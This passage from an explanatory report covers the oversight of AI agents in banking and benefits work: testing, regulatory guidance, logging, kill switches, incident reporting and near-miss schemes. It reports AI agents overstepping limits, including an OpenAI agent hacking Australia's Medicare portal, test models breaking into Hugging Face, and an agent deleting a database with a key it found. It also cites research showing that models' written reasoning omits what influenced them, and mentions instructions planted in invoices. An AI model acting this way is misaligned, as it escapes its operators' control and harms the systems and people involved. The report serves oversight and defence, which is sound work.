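The bank should compare the versions case by case as well as in total. For example, the old model might fail 36 of the 3,000 cases and the new one only 20, but 15 of those 20 might be cases the old model got right, all with the same return code. The new model would then be better overall but have a new systematic fault. The bank could still release it and have clerks handle cases with that return code.

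Full retesting can take weeks, which is a serious problem if the update fixes a security hole. If the supplier will keep the old version running, the bank can run the new one alongside it without letting the new one act. If the old version is unsafe or about to be withdrawn, the bank can go back to a limited release, giving the new version some of the work and clerks the rest. US regulators accept a similar compromise for ordinary models. When the need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validating it if the bank monitors the model more closely or limits its use.

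An agent may also need new tests when it is put to a new use, even if its software hasn't changed. Mayer Brown notes that, in the OCC's view, a tool approved for internal research may need further review before customers use it or staff base decisions on it. A model that drafts notes for payment specialists can leave out facts they already know, but the same omission could mislead a customer.

### US guidance on model risk leaves agents out

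American banks already have a method for testing statistical models, such as one that gives a payment a 0.83 probability of fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) contains the current version. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. SR 26-2 replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

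The agencies describe good practice for such models. Developers may test a model on data they didn't use to build it, including data from a different period. Validation normally comes before first use, and involves examining the model's design and comparing its results with what happened. The people who challenge the model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. The bank keeps monitoring the model after release because customers and markets change. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even if a supplier won't reveal its code or data.

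The Federal Reserve states that this guidance isn't enforceable and that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies don't elaborate, but agents would have fit poorly under their definition of a model, which is a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A repair agent produces a series of actions instead. At the fictional bank, the guidance therefore covers the fraud-scoring model that the agent consults, but not the agent that reads the score and sends the money.

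Under the footnote, banks should still use their existing risk management to determine the controls for anything left out, and the laws on payments, lending and customer data still apply. The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap for examiners without adding requirements. The agencies also have 2023 guidance on outside suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies have proposed replacing it with a less prescriptive version, which they wouldn't enforce directly either.

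Examiners are asking about agents even though the guidance excludes them. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, US regulators have asked banks how they limit agents, approve and audit their actions, and shut them down. A bank that kept evidence from each stage of release could answer most of these questions. It can also apply the guidance voluntarily, and the parts about independent challenge, later data and monitoring suit an agent well.

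The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, said the agencies planned to ask the industry about model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents, in a request for information to be issued "in the near future". CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as a plan in June, as did CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) in July. By the end of November, there was no public sign that the agencies had issued it.

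The FDIC did publish a separate request in late November about how it examines banks' information technology. In it, the agency acknowledges that banks may need room to pilot and improve new tools before connecting them fully to critical systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The FDIC wants to know how examiners can tell properly controlled experiments from badly managed ones. Staged release is one possible answer, because an examiner could ask for the limits on each stage and the results that justified moving to the next. Comments are due 45 days after formal publication, so any change to examinations is still some time away.

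### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026, Britain's FCA released 20 short case studies of good and poor practice from real firms. They create no new rules, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), and the FCA plans to update them as the technology changes.

The Paypers (2026) reports that some firms launched automated services for customers with too little testing, added governance only after deployment, or did not update their monitoring when their systems changed. One of the better firms had an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before deployment.

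The FCA also found that careful firms test outcomes for customers with different characteristics and keep monitoring those outcomes after release, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. These firms manage their suppliers closely enough to plan for model updates. For agents, the FCA wants "continuous, conditional assurance", The Paypers reports. Assurance is evidence, preferably checked by someone independent, that a system and its safeguards work as claimed. "Conditional" presumably means that the evidence is valid only while the conditions it depends on hold, so a firm could not rely on last year's test of a model that the supplier has since replaced.

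### Agent reliability profiles

Those conditions are hard for an outsider to check if every bank describes its agents differently. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes a standard record for each agent in use. Mike Hsu formerly led the OCC as acting comptroller. He and two of his five co-authors are affiliated with MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

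A profile makes one limited claim, that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. The boundary has four parts, and each must be specific enough for a test to prove it false. For the repair agent, it might look like this:

| Part of the boundary | The bank's claim | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | The agent makes minor corrections alone and hands account changes to a clerk | Approval logs show clerks accepting everything without looking |
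| Operating conditions | It handles stuck outgoing payments with a return code on the approved list | It carries on with a code that isn't on the list |
| Permitted and prohibited actions | It can correct an address but can't change an amount | Its login allows a changed amount |
| Controls | The payment system enforces a cap of $300,000 an hour on account changes | The cap exists in the documentation but not in the live system |

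The evidence has three levels. The bank compiles its own evidence for an "asserted" profile, tests the agent in its own environment for a "validated" one, and has a qualified outsider run the same tests for a "verified" one. The bank can't issue the profile if the agent fails any of certain minimum safety standards, however good the agent's average performance. This rule is sensible for payments, because a repair that drains an account is unacceptable even if 1,999 others are good.

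Each profile covers an exact combination of model version, tools, permissions and surroundings. It expires after a set period or when one of these changes materially, so a supplier's update could void it immediately. The proposal is still a working draft and leaves out some important questions, including whether an agent treats customers fairly. A benefits office whose agent has a verified profile would therefore still need to compare the agent's results across different groups of claimants.

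Testing each agent separately would be a huge task at banks where staff build their own. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY's report that 20,000 of its employees build agents on its Eliza platform. They suggest a profile for the platform itself, which sets a limit on what any agent built there can do. Testers would try to get an agent past that limit, and a single success would void the platform's profile and the profile of every agent that relies on it.

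## Detecting, stopping and reversing wrong actions

An agent that has passed every test will still get some live payments wrong. The cost of a fault depends mostly on how long the agent keeps working before something stops it, and then on how much of the money the bank can recover.

### What to record

After a wrong payment, an investigator has to work out from records what the agent did. Keeping enough records to reconstruct significant actions is among the measures drawn from the OCC's framework in the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). For the $20,000 payment to the timber supplier, the bank would need these:

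| Record | What it contains | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The payment record and the invoice, exactly as the model received them | Did the invoice contain a planted instruction? |
| Sources | The message the invoice came from; the edition of the bank's guidance in use | Was the guidance out of date? |
| Tool calls | Each of the 12 requests, with its values, the reply and the time | Did the name check run, and what was the result? |
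| Approvals | Who approved the new account, and what her screen showed | Did the clerk see the invoice? |
| Versions | The model, the standing instructions and the tool settings | Did the errors start with an update? |

Every log entry for a case needs the same case number, or staff won't be able to match tool calls to customers, as happened with Guda and colleagues' vetting system. EU trading firms already keep some of these records. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which covers trading by computer program, a firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. When someone changes the software, the firm records the date, the nature of the change, who made it and who approved it.

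Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that US banks have done more to keep such records out of their own agents' reach since July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The log also holds customers' messages and invoices, so it needs the same protection as their accounts.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

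At step 12 of the repair, the agent records why it changed the account. This explanation may be no more reliable than the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked".

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but an investigator still couldn't tell from a model's written reasoning alone whether it left out the real cause.

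The note is still worth keeping as a lead. If it describes a successful name check but the log contains none, the investigator has found at least part of the fault.

### Checking against the ledger or case file

Reconciliation means comparing two sets of records kept by different people or systems. Software independent of the repair agent could compare the customers' original instructions with the bank's ledger. Each instruction should match at most one outgoing payment, for the same amount and to either the same account or one that a clerk approved.

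This check catches an altered amount or a second release of the same payment. It misses a duplicate when the builder has already paid by another route, because the ledger then shows two genuine instructions. It also misses a forged invoice that a clerk has approved. To catch these, the bank needs outside information, such as the supplier's confirmation that the money arrived. Under the EU trading regulation, firms must likewise compare their own logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, in real time if the other side supplies its data in real time.

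A benefits office can run similar comparisons. One daily search could list every claim that is approved in the case file but has no payment in the payment system. Another could list every reduced award whose file has no evidence about the claimant's income for the relevant period.

### How much money is at risk before someone stops the agent

Exposure is the largest loss that can build up before someone notices a wrong action and stops it. If every repair goes wrong, the agent misdirects $4 million an hour:

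exposure = $4 million × hours until the agent stops

The bank might get some of this back, but probably less of it as time passes. The recovery rates below are assumptions:

| When the bank stops the agent | Money misdirected | Assumed share recovered | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 15 minutes | $1 million | 80% | $200,000 |
| After 1 hour | $4 million | 70% | $1.2 million |
| At the end of the day | $40 million | 40% | $24 million |

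Waiting until the end of the day multiplies the misdirected money by 40 and the final loss by 120. These figures assume that the cap on account changes has also failed, since a working cap would keep the total far lower.

The clerk on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking anybody, because the agent keeps acting while staff decide. If it is misdirecting $4 million in payments an hour, spending ten minutes looking for a manager with the authority to stop it would let it misdirect about $670,000 more. Stopping it by mistake for half an hour would only delay about 100 payments.

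### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital traded for 45 minutes before the firm stopped it. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

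Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the function. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new software on the router's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work.

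From about 8:01 am on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began processing 212 customer orders. It kept sending new orders to the exchanges after filling the originals, and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

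Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, gave no automatic alert and fell behind under the heavy volume. Engineers looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

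Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had bet about $3.15 billion against others. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the loss.

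Comparing the orders entering and leaving the router would have exposed the fault, since 212 went in and millions came out. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdown for some strategies, so the firm had the technology to halt a program. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

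### Stopping an agent, step by step

The fastest stop is a circuit breaker, a rule that halts an agent automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. Suppose the fictional bank reconciles every payment as soon as the agent releases it, and that this catches every failed repair. About 24 repairs fail on an ordinary day, an average of 0.6 every 15 minutes. If the breaker halts the agent at five failures in 15 minutes, ordinary failures would trigger it by chance about once every three months. If every repair began to fail, the fifth failure would usually come after about 90 seconds, by which time $100,000 would have been misdirected.

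In practice, checks miss some failures, so the breaker should also count bounced payments and requests the payment system blocks. A blocked request loses no money, but five in quick succession suggest that something is wrong with the agent. The EU trading regulation requires a similar mechanism. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

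A kill switch lets a person halt an agent and withdraw its access at once. The bank needs one for problems the breaker doesn't measure, such as a missing payment reported by a supplier. The switch should make the payment system reject every request from the agent, because the model may not follow a message telling it to stop. It must also work on all copies of the agent. According to Hindustan Times, banks are reviewing kill switches that can disconnect an agent and identify any processes the agent has created.

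Many banks may not have such a switch. In a Wolters Kluwer study, 72% of banks lacked kill switches and failure reporting for AI models (Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software to banks, so it has an interest in finding gaps.

Halting the program doesn't cancel its keys, so the bank should next disable the agent's identity, cancel its unused tokens and change any other key the agent could have read. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a key it had found in an unrelated file. The bank should not delete the agent's identity, because investigators will need it to interpret the log.

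Some repairs will be half-finished. If each takes three minutes, about ten are open at any moment, and staff need to sort them by the last step the agent completed:

- Before step 10, the agent has changed nothing, and the case can go back in the queue.
- Between steps 10 and 11, the payment record contains a new account number but the money hasn't left. A clerk restores the old number, or the next person to open the case might release the payment to the wrong account.
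- Between steps 11 and 12, the money has left but the case still looks open. A clerk checks the ledger and closes the case, or someone might pay the supplier again.

Meanwhile, other staff ask the receiving banks to freeze any money the agent misdirected. Engineers can look for the cause on the test copy. Knight Capital's engineers looked for the cause on the live system, and their fix spread the fault.

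### The harm a stop can do, and the skill to take over

The bank now has 2,000 stuck payments a day and only the five people who used to review the agent's work to repair them. If each repairs 100 a day, the backlog grows by 1,500 payments, or $30 million, every day, and some of those payments could be wages. A benefits office that halts an agent handling new claims could leave applicants without money for food. A bank that switches off a fraud-detection agent has to choose between letting fraudulent payments through and freezing honest customers' payments. Hindustan Times reports that banks are testing backup processes for fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews for this reason.

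Circuit breakers also give outsiders a way to disrupt a bank. Someone who sends a dozen crude forgeries might trigger enough blocked requests to halt all repairs. The bank can reduce this risk by stopping only part of the agent's work. If the problem involves changes of account, the bank can suspend those 100 cases, which five clerks could handle, and let the agent go on correcting postcodes. If nobody knows how far the fault extends, the bank needs to stop the agent completely.

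Staff can take over only if they still know how to do the work. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that points out growths. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of these examinations before the change and 22% after it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but clerks who only approve repairs could lose their skill in the same way.

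The fictional bank could reserve 100 repairs a day for people, which is one clerk's work. If 20 trained staff took turns, each would practise about once a month. At five extra minutes per repair, this would cost about $420 a day. This arrangement wouldn't provide enough people for a long stoppage, so the bank also needs a plan for calling in the other 15 and a list of which payments to repair first.

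### What trading rules require, and how far they fit agents

Trading firms were dealing with fast automated errors before banks began using AI agents. According to the SEC, the US market access rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose size or price suggests a mistake. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that its controls comply.

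The rule already applied to Knight in 2012. When Knight assessed itself, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Firms still make mistakes with the rule. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits or had inadequate procedures for changing them during the day. FINRA recommends regularly testing whether blocks trigger.

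The EU regulation is more specific about stopping. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, confirmed in its answer *Kill functionality* (2017) that this covers every exchange the firm uses. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and an independent risk team must monitor trading alongside the trader. The firm must also be able to shut a program down without causing disorder in the market, and must test its arrangements every year.

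These rules don't cover the repair agent. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) explains that EU law defines algorithmic trading by whether a program sets the details of an order. The rules don't mention AI either. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that trading firms should consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments, but that expectation comes from a non-binding ESMA (2026) briefing for supervisors.

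A bank could adopt the controls voluntarily, but some would fit an agent better than others:

| Trading control | Equivalent for the repair agent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | Maximum payment | Well |
| Limit on repeated executions | Halt after a set number of similar actions | Well for releases; poorly if the agent causes the same harm in different ways |
| Price limits based on the market | None for an account number | Poorly |
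| Cancelling unexecuted orders | Cancelling payments still in the queue | Well for payments; not at all for emails the agent has sent |
| Reconciliation with exchanges' records | Comparison with the ledger and receiving banks | Well for money; poorly for records the agent has merely read |

The most serious gap is the lack of a market price to check payments and awards against. A program can compare the price and quantity of every trading order with the market in a fraction of a second, but it can't use market data to check a timber supplier's account number or a claimant's award. A wrong account number has the same format as a right one, so the bank has to compare it with the customer's instruction or ask the supplier.

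Agents also use many tools, and each may have its own limit. An agent could stay under its limits for payments, emails and record changes while doing harm with all three. FINRA criticises brokers that rely on several separate controls without considering them together, and a bank could make the same mistake with its agents.

### What can be undone

The chance of reversing an action depends on who has to agree to it and on what has happened since.

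| Action | How someone could reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The cardholder's bank disputes it through the card network, often within about four months | The merchant may contest the claim |
| Instant payment | The sending bank asks the receiving bank to return the money | The payment is final, and the money may be gone |
| Securities trade | An exchange cancels it in narrow circumstances; otherwise the firm trades back at the current price | Any loss from a change in price |
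| Deleted record | Staff restore it from a separate backup | Changes made since the last backup |
| Disclosed data | Nobody can reliably reverse it; the bank can ask for deletion and change account numbers | Copies may survive |
| Stopped benefit | The office restarts it and pays the arrears | Debt, hunger or an eviction |

Exchanges rarely cancel a firm's mistaken trades. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, exchanges and FINRA amended their rules on cancelling clearly erroneous trades, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. EU rules require exchanges to be able to cancel trades after certain malfunctions of their own systems, rather than a trading firm's, according to the FCA's copy of *Commission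 Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*.

The bank can make some actions easier to reverse by delaying them. Suppose it holds every payment to a changed account for 15 minutes after the agent releases it. If something stops the agent within that time, staff can cancel the queued payments before any money leaves. This would briefly delay 100 payments a day. Railway's delay before deletion does the same for records. But a delay doesn't help if a fault stays hidden for two weeks.

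Reversals can go wrong too. A program that tries to reverse every payment from the faulty period will include correct payments to suppliers, and some customers may then face late fees. Staff should check the list of payments to be reversed against the ledger, then reverse ten by hand before doing the rest.

### What supervisors asked in June and October 2026

In June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about kill switches for AI systems in routine examinations, three unnamed sources told Reuters in a report carried by CNA. Examiners also asked who had the authority to intervene, what contingency plans the bank had if an AI system failed, and whether the bank could leave a supplier after a safety breach. Leaving a supplier is harder than shutting a system down because the bank has to test the replacement model before relying on it.

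By October, US supervisors were asking more directly about agents, including how banks could shut them down. European supervisors were pressing banks harder on recovery, Khaleej Times reports. British authorities encouraged the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, which uses separate systems that can take over if an attack compromises the main ones. These systems are expensive, and the authorities planned to work with banks on them without adding new requirements. The European Central Bank had given lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks, including better backups.

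Most of this European pressure concerns outside attackers rather than a bank's own faulty agent. A separate system that can make payments would help against both, provided the agent has no access to it. According to one source, supervisors also asked eurozone banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. This request applies directly to agents, and significant gaps remained at some firms.

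Most of the evidence on these questions comes from anonymous sources, and US regulators had not yet told banks what to do. A bank can still prepare a good answer by holding a drill. It could halt the repair agent on a normal working day, time how long the last payment takes to stop, and have clerks process the queue by hand until the evening.

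## Reporting failures and near misses

After stopping a faulty agent, an institution may have to tell a regulator what happened, sometimes within hours. Most existing reporting duties apply only after harm, disruption or a security breach, so they do not cover many agent failures. They exclude almost all near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone caught them or by chance.

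### Reporting duties and their deadlines

The EU's reporting rules for finance come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The UK's come from the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) and a matching policy from another regulator, the PRA. The table lists these alongside four other duties.

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status |
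|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, for EU financial firms | A major technology or payment incident | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and at most 24 hours after the firm learns of it | The firm's financial supervisor | In force since January 2025 |
| US 36-hour rule, for banks | A computer incident that materially disrupts the bank, or probably will | 36 hours after the bank decides that it qualifies | The bank's main federal regulator | In force; banks have had to comply since May 2022 |
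| UK operational incident rules, for financial firms | An incident that risks intolerable harm to consumers, the soundness of firms, or market stability | 24 hours after the firm decides that it qualifies; for payment firms, 4 hours after detection | The FCA, the PRA or both, through one form | Adopted; applies from 18 March 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for providers of high-risk AI | A death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | Adopted; in practice from December 2027 for benefits and credit |
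| EU and UK data protection law, for banks and public bodies | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the organisation learns of it | The data protection authority | In force |
| US federal incident guidelines, for government agencies | A possible compromise of a federal system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | 1 hour after the agency's security team identifies it | CISA | In force |

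Nearly all of these deadlines start running when the institution notices the problem or decides how serious it is. If the fictional bank's agent misdirects $20 million over two weeks before a supplier complains, no deadline runs during those two weeks. A short deadline may even give a careless firm a reason not to look closely for problems.

The US rule also requires a bank's technology suppliers to warn it about serious disruptions that have lasted, or are likely to last, four hours or more. But a model update that makes the agent choose the wrong accounts might not disrupt the service, since the agent would keep working at full speed. The supplier might then have no duty under this rule to tell anyone.

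### Three failures at the fictional bank

Suppose the repair agent sends 50 payments, totaling $1 million, to wrong accounts. This would take it 15 minutes if every repair failed. On another day, it reads customers' messages unrelated to its cases but changes nothing. On a third day, a clerk refuses a payment that the agent has prepared for a thief's account. The table applies the federal guidelines to a hypothetical benefits agency with a similar agent.

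| Duty | 50 misdirected payments | Reading outside the task | A clerk stops a bad payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Probably | Only if an outsider caused it or the effects are wide | No |
| US 36-hour rule | Probably not | No | No |
| UK incident rules | Depends on the harm to customers | Unlikely | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No for payments; possibly for benefits | No |
| Data protection law | Possibly, if strangers see personal details | Yes, unless people are unlikely to be at risk | No |
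| US federal guidelines | Possibly | Yes | Probably not |

Under DORA, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and passes two of several thresholds. The misdirected $1 million would probably pass the threshold for costs and losses, which is €100,000 before any recovery. The incident would then need to pass one more, such as lasting over 24 hours or affecting customers in two EU countries. The US rule is much harder to trigger, because fifty payments are a small part of a large bank's business and the bank can go on serving its other customers while it tries to recover the money.

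In the UK, whether the bank must report depends partly on who was waiting for the money. If it refunds 50 building firms the same afternoon, it might reasonably decide that nobody suffered intolerable harm, but that would be harder to defend if the payments were wages or house deposits. The FCA rejected numerical thresholds because they would have to fit firms of very different sizes. It treats several events with one root cause as a single incident, so the bank can't avoid a report by assessing the 50 payments one at a time.

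When an agent reads data outside its task, the incident falls mainly under data protection law. Under DORA, malicious access to a critical service that could lead to data loss also counts as a major incident, even if no other threshold is passed. A bank would therefore probably have to report an agent opening messages because of a planted instruction, but might not have to if the agent opened the same messages through its own error. US banks have a separate duty, under guidance from 2005, to tell their regulator about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information.

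None of the incident-reporting duties clearly covers the payment that the clerk stopped. The bank might have to file a suspicious activity report about the forger, but that report goes to financial crime authorities and need not explain why the agent accepted the forged invoice.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The best-known failure to report an AI agent's actions promptly involved Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance programme. The agency had not deployed the agent or given it any access.

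OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament. Without an account or password, the agent got the server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

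OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the incident "minor" for personal privacy, but that the government still described OpenAI's disclosure as inadequate.

The news travelled slowly at both ends:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
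|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |

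OpenAI had sent its warning to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, not to the agency's 24-hour security centre. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

Services Australia hadn't detected the break-in, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Auditors had already judged the agency's management of cyber incidents only "partly effective", GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports. The agency agreed to 10 recommendations from that audit, according to the audit office ANAO.

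### What a deadline would have changed

If the clock had started on 12 August, a 24-hour deadline would have brought the warning forward by 28 days, a 72-hour deadline by 26 days, and the AI Act's 15-day deadline by 14 days. This matters mostly because the portal's weakness was still there in September. For at least four weeks, OpenAI knew a way into the portal that the agency didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

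A reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI hadn't yet found the incident. It found it later, in a review of billions of past agent runs. A reporting law would therefore also need to require companies to check their agents' logs within a set time. A deadline for sending the report also wouldn't have shortened the delay inside the government, where the news took another nine days after the email arrived to reach the national cyber coordinator.

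OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of incidents caused by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech news report based on Reuters. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider requiring misbehaving AI to be reported within a fixed time. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

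The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Australian government has not defined a reportable incident or how "rapidly" a company must report one. The planned duties are for companies that develop the most advanced models, so they generally would not cover an Australian bank whose own agent misdirected 50 payments. HeadTopics reports that the government has promised to clarify when agencies must report and escalate cyber incidents, after Services Australia took four days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate about one.

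### The FCA's October statement on near misses

When the FCA consulted on its new rules, some firms asked it to exclude near misses explicitly. It did so in the final version, published in March 2026. It wrote that firms "do not have to report near-misses", and that the rules don't cover events that could have caused harm but haven't. Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* also notes this exclusion in its guide for firms.

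The Paypers reports that on 19 October the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near misses. The Legal 500 describes this as an extension of the FCA's existing rules on major incidents. Rusu called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority and said it was becoming a national security priority too.

A speech can't amend a rule, so the March text still applies. An older duty, Principle 11, makes the two positions easier to reconcile. It requires firms to tell the FCA anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, and the March policy already reminded firms to consider reporting near misses to their supervisor under that principle. Now that the FCA has said it expects to hear about significant near misses, a firm would find it harder to argue that it was reasonable not to report one. The FCA may also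 intend to change the new rules later, but the reported remarks gave no date.

"Significant" is still undefined. The fictional bank could treat a failure as significant if it would have met the reporting threshold had the last safeguard also failed. One forged invoice that a clerk catches would probably not qualify. But if the hourly cap stopped an agent from sending $4 million to the wrong accounts, the bank should tell its supervisor, even though no money left the bank.

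*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls for mandatory incident reporting. The committee lists ten gaps in UK safeguards, including the lack of compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee focuses on developers of advanced models, so its proposals might not settle what a bank that only uses such a model must report.

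### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began receiving the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

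1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with a name and phone number.
2. NASA's analysts read it and look for urgent hazards. If they find one, they alert the FAA without identifying the reporter.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask for more detail.
4. NASA sends back the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of reporting, and removes identifying details from the rest.
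5. The anonymous account goes into a public database.

Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it still will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA hasn't found them in violation during the previous five years.

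NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because the reports are voluntary, nobody can use them to calculate how often a mistake happens, and a rise may only mean that more people have heard of the scheme. Their value is in the descriptions, since a few accounts of the same confusing instruction are enough to justify rewriting it.

### Whether the same conditions could hold in finance and government

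The case for such a scheme is stronger when banks use the same AI models. If a supplier's update caused the same error at ten banks, each might see only a few odd cases, all caught by its clerks. A central office that received ten similar reports in one morning could warn the other banks before any clerk missed the error. The FCA already sees this pattern in ordinary cyber incidents. In 2025, over 40% of them involved an outside supplier.

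Protection for people who report problems would have to work differently in banking than in aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake fears for her own licence. A payments clerk who refuses a forged invoice has done her job well, but the manager who approved the agent and the bank have something to lose if she reports it. The clerk mainly needs protection from her employer, while the bank needs some assurance that a regulator won't fine it for what it reports.

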